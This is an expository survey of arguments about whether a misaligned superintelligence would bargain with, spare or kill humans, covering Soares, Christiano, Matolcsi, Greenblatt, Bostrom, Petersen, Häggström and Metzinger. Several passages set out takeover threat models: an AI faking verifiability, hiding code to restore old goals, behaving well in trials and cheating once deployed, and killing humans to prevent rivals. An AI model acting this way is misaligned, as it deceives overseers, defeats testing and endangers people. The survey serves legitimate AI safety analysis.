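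In one example, an AI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Her good treatment is worth 10 to the AI, and giving the reward would reduce that by 4. Once she has treated it well, the AI gains nothing by giving the reward. Alice foresees this and treats it badly, so it gets 0. If the AI first changes its utility function so that breaking a promise would be very bad for it, and Alice can see the change, she treats it well and it keeps its promise. It ends up with 6, which is better even by the standards of its old goals.

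This works only if the AI cares how others treat it, expects to gain by its present standards, and has a utility function that others can at least partly observe. Miller and colleagues conclude that an AI's goals will depend on its intelligence, since a more intelligent AI will better understand which changes to its utility function would benefit it. They think this conflicts with a strong form of the orthogonality thesis that is meant to hold in every environment. The argument is compatible with Bostrom's own version, which covers only what is possible in principle.

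Reputation matters less to an AI that can rewrite itself. If it cheats one partner in public, it can win the next partner's trust by visibly changing its goals, so it loses less by cheating, and others will give its record less weight. But once everyone knows that an AI could make itself honest, it will look suspicious if it doesn't.

Complete honesty isn't always in an AI's interest, though. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and only raid the fields if they can't tell. Suppose the AI loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 3 if the fields are raided. If it can't lie, attackers can tell from its silence when the castle is weak, so it loses 5 on average. If attackers know it can lie, they learn nothing from what it says,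 so they raid the fields and it loses only 3.

An AI's old goals would be best served if it only seemed to change them. It might hide code that restores them years later. With its new goals, the AI wouldn't want this and might use a lot of computing power to look for such code, but its partners would still have to worry about it. They would worry less if they were AI systems that could search its program themselves.

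According to Miller and colleagues, an AI that is far stronger than any other agent has no reason to make any of these changes. An AI that expects to reach that position soon has little reason to make them. The argument therefore applies to humans mainly while the AI still needs their goodwill, which is also when humans most need to know whether its new goals are permanent.

### Soares's objection

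Nate Soares, one of the two inventors of functional decision theory, argued in 2022 against the hope that a superintelligence with a good decision theory would leave humans a share of the universe as its part of a bargain with those who built it. An agent that follows functional decision theory cooperates with its copy only because doing so gets it more of what it wants. It would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, because cooperation benefits it only if the other side's choice depends on its own. Soares thinks human choices wouldn't depend on the AI's in this way, because humans don't reason as it does and can't read its program well enough to know what it will do.

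He imagines an AI locked in a secure computer that offers humans half the universe for its release. They examine its program and estimate a 50 per cent chance that it will keep its word. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than anything they can expect from the next AI, so they let it out. But they would have let it out for the same reason if it had been planning to cheat, so it gets the whole universe by cheating and only half by keeping its word.

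The condition for an honest deal is easy to write down. Let *a* be the probability that humans release the AI if it would keep the bargain, and *b* the probability that they release it if it would cheat. If it promises them a share *s* of everything, keeping the bargain pays only when

(1 − *s*)*a* > *b*

A half share gives the AI a reason to be honest only if humans are more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a dishonest one trying to look honest. The AI has a reason to make itself easy to check, but in Soares's view it has a stronger reason to *seem* easy to check. It could include parts that only another superintelligence would understand, and so remain trustworthy to other AIs while cheating humans. He also doubts that careful experts would decide whether to release it. A company whose rivals were close behind might release the AI whatever the inspection found.

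Soares adds that a successful inspection would make the bargain unnecessary. People who could tell that an AI would keep a complicated promise, and that the promise meant what they thought it meant, could probably also recognise or build an AI that would treat them well without a bargain.

### Replies to Soares

One reply, which follows from the inequality, is that if the AI promises only 1 per cent, humans need very little skill at telling honest systems from dishonest ones. It is enough to release honest ones 51 per cent of the time and dishonest ones 50 per cent of the time, since 0.99 × 0.51 is just over 0.50. Soares answers that such averages over many possible AI systems are irrelevant, because what matters is whether the humans' decision about this particular AI depended on what it would do. After its release, the AI can check which parts of its program they examined. If they missed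 the part that controls whether it keeps promises, then whether it would cheat had no effect on their decision. This seems right, but humans would still get their share in cases where they did examine that part, so better inspection would still help them.

Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, replies that researchers may learn to extract what an AI knows, including its plans, and that this would supply the missing link between its choice and theirs. Noosphere89 also expects AI systems to improve gradually enough for human understanding to keep up, and considers escape from a secure computer harder for them than Soares does. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that researchers will succeed in extracting the AI's knowledge, which Soares considers the hard part.

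Humans might also test an AI without understanding its program. A developer who tests the AI in a realistic trial and releases it only if it behaves well acts like Newcomb's predictor, using a run of the AI itself as the model. If trials caught 60 per cent of dishonest systems and passed every honest one, *b* would be 0.4, and the AI would do better by keeping even a half-share bargain. Soares expects a superintelligence to know when it is no longer in a trial, because the real world contains far more computing power than any test. It could then behave well in every trial and cheat later, and *b* would return to 1. Testing works better against an AI that can't reliably tell a trial from the real world, or that must decide whether to cheat before it has much power.

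Whether inspection makes bargaining pointless is harder to settle. Checking a finished program can be much easier than writing one, just as checking a solved sudoku is easier than solving it. Humans might therefore be able to verify a promise made by an AI with strange goals without knowing how to give an AI good ones. But they would also have to verify that the AI understood the promise, and "a good future for humanity" is much harder to define than a quantity of zinc.

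Soares's argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that an AI would cooperate with humans just because it is rational. It is a weaker objection to bargains made early, with modestly capable systems that people have studied closely. Two AI systems are better placed to cooperate with each other than with humans, since they may be able to read each other. They could build a joint successor that pursued a mixture of their goals, and gradually move their resources to it while both monitored the transfer. If that happens, better decision theory could help AI systems cooperate with each other against humans.

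### The same commitments support extortion

An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must agree how to divide $100 or get nothing. If one has visibly changed its utility function so that accepting less than $80 would be terrible for it, the other does best to take the remaining $20. If both have made this change, neither gets anything.

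Very intelligent agents could still end up in that position. Suppose an AI must commit before it knows what the other has done, and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the other will yield. Demanding 80 dollars would get it 56 dollars on average, compared with 50 from an even split. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues more generally that a strategy which ends in wasteful conflict may still have been the best one available beforehand.

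Program games allow extortion too. Tennenholtz showed that their equilibria include every outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, as Lance Fortnow notes in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can secure 1 point. One player could therefore submit a program that cooperates 40 per cent of the time with an opponent that always cooperates with it, and always defects against any other opponent. A victim that gives in gets 1.2 points on average and the extortionist gets 4.2, while a victim that resists gets at most 1. Being able to read each other's programs therefore makes fair cooperation possible, but no more likely than extortion.

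Some decision theories are easier to exploit than others. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. She gets a letter from an honest and perfect predictor, who says he sent it only because exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. An evidential reasoner pays, because paying would prove she has no termites. Causal and functional reasoners refuse, since paying can't remove termites. The evidential reasoner loses $1,000 because it treats its own choice as evidence, which is also why it cooperates with a copy of itself.

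A functional reasoner also has a reason to refuse ordinary threats. Agents that can predict its behaviour will threaten it if they expect it to give in, but they gain nothing from threats if it never does. Miller and colleagues likewise expect AI systems to make themselves visibly unwilling to pay blackmailers, though they note that blackmail is hard to define. A demand for 80 of the 100 dollars resembles blackmail, while a café's refusal to hand over a coffee without payment doesn't. An agent with the wrong definition would reject ordinary trades or give in to extortion.

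Refusal protects an agent only if the extortionist can predict it. An AI might predict humans well enough to know which threats would work on them, while they could only guess whether the AI meant to carry out its threats. People also can't rewrite their own preferences to make refusal certain. They could pass a law against giving in to threats, as some governments do for ransom payments, but the AI would have good reason to doubt that officials would obey the law if a city were at stake.

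## Sparing humans because it costs little or may be rewarded

An AI may become so powerful that humans have nothing to sell it, can't punish it and can't check its promises. It might still leave them alone because it would give up almost nothing by doing so. It might also suspect that someone more powerful than itself will reward it for sparing them.

### A tiny share of the sunlight

By the time sunlight has travelled Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth blocks only a disc of π*r*², where *r* is its radius. With a radius of 6,400 kilometres and a distance of 150 million kilometres, Earth's share is

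π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² = (6,400 / 300,000,000)² ≈ 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and still catch more than 99.9999999 per cent of the light. Some people conclude that superintelligence is safe even if nobody can give it good goals, because the solar system has room for everyone.

Yudkowsky replied in 2024 by comparing the AI to Bernard Arnault, a businessman with a fortune of $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to. Even if he gave away his fortune at random in $77 gifts, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. Similarly, leaving a gap in the collectors would mean slightly less energy for the AI, and it needs some reason to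 accept that loss.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Arnault does give to charity, and that humans would be asking to keep something they already have. Both points make the request more likely to succeed with a person, who probably cares somewhat about other people and their property, but not with an AI that cares about neither.

If an AI cared about humans, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Yudkowsky estimates that keeping every human body running would take 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth, although growing people's food takes much more. Whether an AI would spare humans because doing so takes few resources therefore depends on its goals, but a very weak preference for human survival may be enough.

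### How much care would be enough

Sparing humans would probably set an AI back more through delay than through lost sunlight. An AI trying to spread through space quickly could turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, and the heat and pollution would kill everyone. To spare humans, it would have to build more slowly or start somewhere else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano guesses that this would delay it by about a month.

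Delay matters because the universe is expanding. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. That is one in 5 billion of the galaxies a civilisation from Earth could ever reach, so a month's delay puts about one part in 60 billion out of reach.

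Whether an AI that cares only slightly about human survival would accept a month's delay depends on how it weighs its goals against each other. If it divides its resources among them and gives human survival a billionth, that share is sixty times what it would lose by the delay.

The result is very different if the AI adds up everything it values on a single scale. A commenter on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would value eight billion people as much as 8 million stars, so it would give up the solar system to save them. But if a year's delay meant losing three galaxies, or roughly 300 billion stars, the AI would wait only about 14 minutes to save everyone.

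An expected-utility maximiser that values every extra star equally would behave like this. An AI would wait longer if it valued each new galaxy less than the last. It might also find a way to keep people alive with fewer resources, such as moving them into a shelter.

### Soares and Christiano on slight care

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them, and that making it care even slightly is almost as hard as giving it good goals. Christiano replied in the comments that Soares was far too confident. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, and that the main question was whether the AI cared slightly about humans.

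Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about 100 dollars a year. People willingly spend more than that on minor concerns, including wild places and gods they don't believe in. Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent mind, and they care a little about what cows and other powerless creatures want, even though evolution did not specifically favour kindness to other species. Developers, by contrast, train AI systems to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind.

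Christiano also expects AI systems to have many messy preferences, which makes some kindness towards humans more likely. If a mind has a thousand minor preferences, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of favouring human survival, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. But the same arithmetic applies to preferences that would harm humans, and Christiano accepts that an AI might have those instead.

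Soares thinks there are too many ways to care about weak creatures to assume that an AI's care would be good for humans. An AI might grant every human wish, and only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. It might try to satisfy a baby's preferences and have to decide whether the baby should grow up. He suggests that humans who met a young alien civilisation would probably teach it about friendship rather than simply give it what it wanted. An AI could likewise replace humanity with something it liked better.

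Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes noticing when someone objects, and that a kind agent would try something else if the creatures it wanted to help considered its help as bad as murder. The exchange made Soares somewhat more willing to believe that an AI would keep people alive but reshape them.

Christiano gives good reason to doubt that death is nearly certain, but one species is too small a sample to support a precise estimate. Greater coherence could also remove the care he relies on. An AI with a vague fondness for existing people might examine its preferences and decide that it valued happy minds in general and could make better ones from the same materials, which would give it a reason to replace those people.

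### Simulators who pay for kindness

Matolcsi argues that even an AI with no concern for humans could have a selfish reason to spare them. He proposes that if humanity ever builds a superintelligence with good goals and spreads through space, it should do the following:

1. Run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI, and make them so realistic that a young AI can't tell them from the real world.
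2. Watch what each AI does after it takes over its simulated world.
3. Give it 10 planets in the real universe if it spares the humans. If it harms them, or starts testing whether its world is real, stop it and give it at most a computer to run on.

To receive the planets, the AI must change its program so that it will never harm the humans and will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes intelligent enough to detect a simulation. An AI in the real world would face the same choice without knowing its world was real, and the restriction would still bind it after it found out. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson and to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

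An AI that cares only about resources should spare humans when

*pR* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of a reward, *R* is its size and *C* is the expected cost. In Matolcsi's example, the reward is 10 planets and the cost is one planet, which the AI gives up only if its world is real. If the only possibilities are a real world and a simulation that rewards kindness, the condition is 10*p* > 1 − *p*. The AI should then spare humans if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

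The probability *p* depends partly on how many civilisations keep control of their AI. Suppose only one in a million does, and an AI considers itself equally likely to be any of the AIs in its position, real or simulated. Each successful civilisation must then run about 100,000 simulations to raise *p* to 1/11. At 10 planets per simulation, that is a million planets, or one for each real Earth whose people lost control. A civilisation that owned one galaxy would have enough planets to do this.

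Soares objected that humanity's success might require the equivalent of 75 lucky coin tosses. About 4 × 10²² Earths would then fail for each one that succeeded, and the survivors would have to promise more than 20 planets for every star they could reach. Matolcsi replied that the AI should also consider civilisations that resembled ours 200 years ago, some of which may have had much better chances. Soares also doubted that the survivors would want to use their resources this way. Matolcsi says he would, and that a small group could provide the planets without everyone's agreement.

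### When destruction earns the reward

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post compared such arguments to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. A familiar objection is that a different god might punish believers. Simulators might likewise reward an AI for destroying humans, perhaps because they want to find ruthless allies. If *q* is the probability of this and *D* is the size of that reward, the condition for sparing humans becomes

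*pR* − *qD* > *C*

The table uses rewards of 10 planets for either behaviour and a cost of one planet if the world is real.

| Chance that sparing earns the reward (*p*) | Chance that destruction does (*q*) | Expected gain from sparing, in planets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | −0.45 |
| 20% | 0% | +1.20 |
| 20% | 5% | +0.75 |
| 20% | 15% | −0.15 |

In the last row, kind simulators are still more likely than cruel ones, but the difference is too small to make up for what the AI gives up by sparing humans. The result can also change if the cruel simulators offer a larger reward. With *p* at 20 per cent and *q* at 5 per cent, a reward of 30 planets for destroying humans makes sparing them worth −0.25.

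Matolcsi thinks kind simulators are more likely than hostile ones. He argues that anyone who simulates Earth just before it builds powerful AI probably comes from a similar civilisation, and that the descendants of humans would have at least as much reason to run such a simulation as a hostile AI would. His post would also give an AI some evidence that humans want to offer such rewards. Greenblatt also sees little reason why anyone would reward an AI for killing powerless humans, except perhaps to carry out a threat. These arguments seem right, but they don't settle whether the possibility of being simulated favours sparing humans overall, which depends on numbers that nobody knows how to estimate.

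The argument also works only if the AI would give up a visible planet for a possible reward from beings it has never seen. Matolcsi accepts that some AIs might dismiss the idea. A more consistent expected-utility maximiser is less likely to ignore a small chance of a large reward. Coherence could therefore help humans, but it would also make the AI just as responsive to a reward for destroying them.

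### Norms of other civilisations

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers a wider range of powerful observers. His "cosmic host" is whoever has the most influence over reality at the largest scale, such as advanced alien civilisations, simulators, other superintelligences or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, because the universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, or we may live in a simulation.

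Members of the host might develop shared norms, as countries do. They could do this through direct contact or by predicting one another's choices, much as the programs in the previous section cooperated by reading each other. Bostrom suggests they could even influence places they can't reach. If an AI here cares about what happens in a distant galaxy, the civilisation controlling it could treat the AI's interests well or badly depending on how it expects the AI to behave.

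The AI would then have a selfish reason to obey the norms, but the norms might not protect humans. Bostrom says only that the host *might* care about the welfare of individuals in places it doesn't control. His main advice is that humans should build an AI that respects cosmic norms, even if these conflict with human ones. He also leaves open how the host would weigh different interests. Eight billion humans would have some influence if each individual had one vote, but almost none if votes depended on energy.

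*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about what aliens and superintelligences want and whether they think alike. This uncertainty affects both *p* and *q* in the formula above. An AI that knew only that a cosmic host existed would have no reason to expect a reward for sparing humans rather than for using their planet efficiently.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that an AI might have reason to spare humans because other superintelligences might distrust it if it killed its creators. Another replied that those superintelligences would regard humans as something like rocks, since humans can't negotiate with a superintelligence. An AI can break its word to humans and still be a reliable partner for anyone able to punish it.

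### Reasons to remove humans anyway

Soares gives a reason for an AI to kill humans that doesn't depend on their land or energy. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. A commenter replied that an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, using little energy compared with what the person's body needs. If so, surveillance would add little to the resources needed to spare humans.

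Human resistance could make the AI more or less likely to spare people. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that people would fight hard to stay alive, while the AI could get almost identical atoms elsewhere without a fight. But the AI could avoid a fight by releasing a disease that spreads around the world before anyone has symptoms. Christiano expects resistance to put people in the most danger when the AI is fairly weak and might kill most of them because it couldn't otherwise be sure of winning, since a very powerful AI would have little to fear from them.

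He considers competition between AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. If two AIs each double their factories every week, and one stops for four weeks to protect Earth, it ends up one-sixteenth the size of its rival. They would lose almost nothing if both waited, but waiting alone could be disastrous. If the AIs can read each other's programs, they might agree to wait together, provided at least one of them wants humans to survive.

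Matolcsi's reward wouldn't prevent killing during the takeover either. He would reduce the reward according to how many people died, but an AI could gain billions of galaxies by defeating its rivals in the real world. If a nuclear attack even slightly improved its chance of winning, the loss of a few planets wouldn't deter it.

### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He describes his post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

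He attributes about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion and 4 to AIs that actively want to kill or alter people. Most of the rest comes from the takeover itself. For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because it cares or because someone would reward it. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for example because the AI is impatient or is racing others. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that the AI has such a motive and that it protects people from the expansion.

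The commenter who proposed the points for people and stars put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If that figure replaced the 85 per cent in Greenblatt's calculation, slight motivation would protect people only about one time in ten. Greenblatt's estimate therefore depends heavily on the question that divided Soares and Christiano, which his calculation can't settle.

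### Alive, free or living well

An AI could keep humans alive in ways that few of them would choose. It could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the copies on a computer. Yudkowsky has mentioned the possibility that an AI would store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Greenblatt counts some outcomes of this kind as deaths, including scanning people who wouldn't agree to it on reflection and changing people's personalities without their informed consent.

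An AI with only a small motive to spare humans might do so only in the way that takes the fewest resources. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and that keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth. Matolcsi would give 10 planets to an AI that left humans alone on Earth, and 2 to one that kept them only as conscious digital copies.

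Suppose an AI must give up one planet's worth of resources to preserve Earth, but only a thousandth of that to keep everyone as copies. If nobody rewards destruction, the AI does best to preserve Earth when the chance of a reward is above about 11 per cent, and to scan everyone and take the planet when the chance is between 0.05 and 11 per cent. Simulators could make scanning less attractive by giving no reward for copies, but the AI would then have no reason to save anyone when the chance of a reward was below 9 per cent.

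Humans would have limited freedom even in the outcome Matolcsi would reward most. The AI would let them live as they liked on Earth, but it would stop them from building another powerful AI, and they could not remove it if they disliked its decisions. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post compared this to being a pet, though one thought being a happy pet would still be better than being dead.

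## Whether reason leads to moral goals, and whether moral goals preserve humans

The arguments about trade, war, bargaining and simulators all concern how an AI would pursue the final goals it already has. Some philosophers think an ideally rational agent would also examine its goals and give up the bad ones. A superintelligence might then treat humans well because it had concluded that it should, even if no one rewarded or threatened it. This would protect humans only if preserving them is morally better, and some philosophers doubt that it is.

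### Bostrom and Hume

The view that reason can't choose our goals is associated with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. He held that a belief moves someone to act only together with a desire. The belief that a glass contains water makes you reach for it only if you want water. On this view, an AI could know every truth about what is good without acting on it, if it had no desire to do good.

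Bostrom draws on Hume to defend the orthogonality thesis, but argues that it could be true even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override such a belief. It might become extremely intelligent without forming one. Or it might work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing resembling a belief or a desire, and still pursue its goal effectively.

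*The domain of orthogonality* replies that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, they rule out a large share of the combinations of goal and intelligence that Bostrom allows. The agents he describes might still be possible, but they would need an overriding desire, a blind spot or a very alien design. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people often move from arguing that such agents are possible in theory to claiming that hostile AI is likely.

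### Pain on future Tuesdays

Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and whose goals therefore seem irrational. Sharon Street (2009) used a character called Hortense to examine how someone with this indifference would have to plan. Bostrom argued that such a person could still plan flawlessly. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) uses Street's example to argue against Bostrom.

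Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will care about the pain and cancel. To prevent this, she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and on Tuesday she will remember the whole plot.

She is also vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose she has an operation booked for Wednesday that will hurt slightly, and the only Tuesday slot is with a surgeon who will cause her agony. On Monday she pays 10 dollars to move the operation to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning she pays another 10 to move it back. If she foresees this, she may keep the Wednesday appointment, as anyone else would.

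Petersen argues that Hortense in effect changes her final goals twice a week. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to prevent such changes, so she is instrumentally irrational by Bostrom's standard. But her irrationality comes from the change in her goals, not from their strangeness. Street also described someone who feels pain on Tuesdays but never minds it while it lasts. Chappell (2009) points out in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that this person could wake up and tell it was Tuesday from his calm reaction to the pain. Petersen accepts that this person is coherent. A machine whose goal is always to make paperclips has even less internal conflict.

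### Kant's claim that reason binds every agent

Gauthier tried to derive cooperation from self-interest. Immanuel Kant made the stronger claim that reason imposes duties on every agent, whatever its interests. One of his tests for a principle is whether you could will that everyone act on it. Someone who borrows money on a false promise fails this test, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises.

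In 1996 Christine Korsgaard defended the Kantian view that, roughly, people who act for reasons must value their own capacity to choose and can't then consistently deny its value in others. If she is right, and a superintelligence has to be a coherent agent, it will also be an ethical one.

Petersen considers Korsgaard's argument too controversial to rely on, and cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's reply that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek as much suffering as possible. A paperclip maximiser raises the same difficulty, because it could will that every agent make paperclips, and it values its own capacity to choose only as a means of making more of them. So it would not contradict itself by placing no value on a human's choices. Korsgaard's argument seems to work only for an agent that already values itself for its own sake.

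### Learning what counts as a paperclip

Petersen's argument starts from the fact that goals are hard to specify. Someone who tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible must decide whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long does, and whether anything is still a paperclip once there is no paper left and nobody alive to use one. Programmers can't answer all such questions in advance, so the AI has to learn the rest of its goal.

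Petersen calls the obstacle to learning better final goals "Hume's dilemma". If an AI revises its final goal because the goal falls short of some standard, meeting that standard was its real goal all along. If it has no reason for the revision, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Yet people seem to find better goals, as Scrooge does when he comes to value warmth and cheer over money.

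His solution is to use coherence as the standard, in a wider sense that covers beliefs as well as goals. The agent looks for the set of beliefs and goals that fit together best. If its goal both demands and forbids clips under 20 nanometres, or requires a material that doesn't exist, something has to change. Petersen thinks this reasoning leads to ethics in four steps:

1. To carry out long plans, the AI needs its goals to fit those of its future versions.
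2. Software can split and copy itself, so no sharp line separates a future version of the AI from a distinct descendant.
3. The same connection extends backwards. The AI is a successor of the people who designed it, so their intentions help determine what its goal is. It will see that they wanted *useful* paperclips.
4. Those people's goals overlap with other people's in the same way, even if the designer was a mad scientist. The AI therefore looks for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

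The third step is the weakest. A woman who wants her children to take over her farm doesn't contradict herself if she refused to take over her father's shop. Likewise, an AI's reason to pass on its goals isn't a reason to adopt its makers' goals. The makers' intentions matter more while the AI is still unsure of its goal, because they may be its best evidence of what that goal is.

Petersen also acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover goals simple enough to write down in full, such as making clips of one exact alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, partly because several plausible claims must all be true. Six independent claims that were each 82 per cent likely would have about the same chance of all being true.

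### One kind of intelligence or two

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for expecting disaster depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". They summarise the case as two premises, first that a superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and second that the orthogonality thesis is true. In their view, the first premise requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving a given goal. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

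Existing programs play Go far better than humans, but they don't threaten humanity because they process only what is on the board. To be a threat, a program would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to widen the problem as part of general intelligence. Similarly, a general, unlike a foot soldier, considers whether a battle is worth fighting as well as how to carry out an order.

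Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Those who fear such a program think it could work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a mind that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do the same.

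Olle Häggström, who co-wrote the paper on AIs that rewrite their own goals, replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that the program could consider any thought a human could, but argues that it need not accept every claim it considers. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the Moon is made of green cheese. The claim that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, is also false if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go".

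The same applies when an AI considers changing its final goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead will choose whichever goal it expects to lead to more paperclips, which will usually be the one it has. Even if a stronger AI got it to switch by offering it a huge number of paperclips, it would be switching to get more paperclips.

Häggström's reply seems right for an agent with one definite goal. Fraudsters understand honesty well, and this helps them deceive people. But humans often revise their goals because they have several vague ones that conflict, and an AI's goals might also be vague and conflicting. Reflection could then change its goals considerably, although the result would depend on the goals it started with. Häggström discusses Armstrong's related suggestion that reflection might lead superintelligent minds to one of a limited number of stable goals.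 Developers would then need to find out which of these were good and start the AI close to one of the good ones.

### What an objective morality would have to do

Häggström sees one serious threat to his argument, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It combines three claims that philosophers dispute:

- Some morality is objectively true.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
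- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows it will act on it.

Without the third claim, the Go program could know that killing humans was objectively wrong and carry on, because it cares only about Go. If all three claims are true, a paperclip maximiser that became intelligent enough would abandon paperclips. Häggström doubts that all three are true but can't rule it out. He admits that his reply to Müller and Cannon is partly circular, since it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of any kind.

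Even so, humans would be safe only if the true morality favoured their survival. Suppose it is hedonistic utilitarianism, under which the right act is whatever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that an AI with this morality would have reason to turn all available matter into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains produce far less pleasure than that, so the AI would convert them too.

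Bostrom suggested a compromise in which hedonium filled the accessible universe except for a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans could flourish. That would still leave about a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. But people could arrange this only if they could choose the AI's values. An AI compelled to act on hedonistic utilitarianism would have reason to convert the preserve as well, because it would treat the amount of pleasure as the only thing that matters. An equally rational AI that gave people a right not to be killed would have to leave them alive. Müller and Cannon don't assume that morality protects humans either. They think some arguments support the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

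### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines an AI that cares about humans and still concludes that they should stop existing. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, at least for beings like us. He presents the scenario as a tool for thinking rather than a prediction, and does not estimate how likely it is.

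Metzinger begins by assuming that the AI is altruistic, respects human interests, and understands both ethics and human psychology better than people do. It takes the values people already have and looks for the best way to make them consistent. It needn't have discovered objective moral facts, whose existence he denies.

The next premise is empirical. The AI finds that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realise and that their bad experiences almost always outweigh their good ones. Evolution has given them a capacity for self-deception that hides this.

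The AI then adds a premise about value, that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks. It observes that most people think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier, and infers that people implicitly rank preventing suffering above creating happiness.

The last premise is the conceptual claim that no one can suffer from never having existed. The AI concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. People can't accept this because of what Metzinger calls "existence bias", an evolved drive to go on living.

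The empirical premise and the premise about value can each decide the result, as three imaginary lives show.

| Happiness | Suffering | Balance if both count equally | Balance if suffering counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | +50 | +20 |
| 60 | 40 | +20 | −20 |
| 30 | 70 | −40 | −110 |

The first life has a positive balance even if suffering counts double, and the third has a negative balance if suffering gets equal weight. Two people who agree on every fact about the life with 60 and 40 could still disagree about whether it was good that it began. More intelligence might correct an error about how much someone suffers, but it can't determine how much weight suffering should get unless values are something to discover.

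The conceptual premise isn't enough to establish anti-natalism, because someone who never exists can't suffer but can't benefit from avoiding suffering either. To reach that conclusion, the AI must accept another premise about value, that the absence of suffering is good even if nobody benefits, while the absence of happiness is bad only if somebody is deprived of it.

Metzinger accepts that the empirical premise might be false, or that people might make it false. Meditation, drugs or changes to the brain, perhaps with the AI's help, could give human lives a positive balance. Wild animals would still suffer, and he doubts that even a superintelligence could free them.

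### Lives that people want to live

In *A reply to Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor shares some of Metzinger's concern about suffering but objects that the AI in the thought experiment considers only how lives feel. People also have goals and find meaning in pursuing them. A mountaineer may spend most of an expedition cold, frightened and in pain, yet be glad for decades to have gone. If what people want for their lives counts, adding up their pleasant and unpleasant moments isn't enough to show that their lives were bad.

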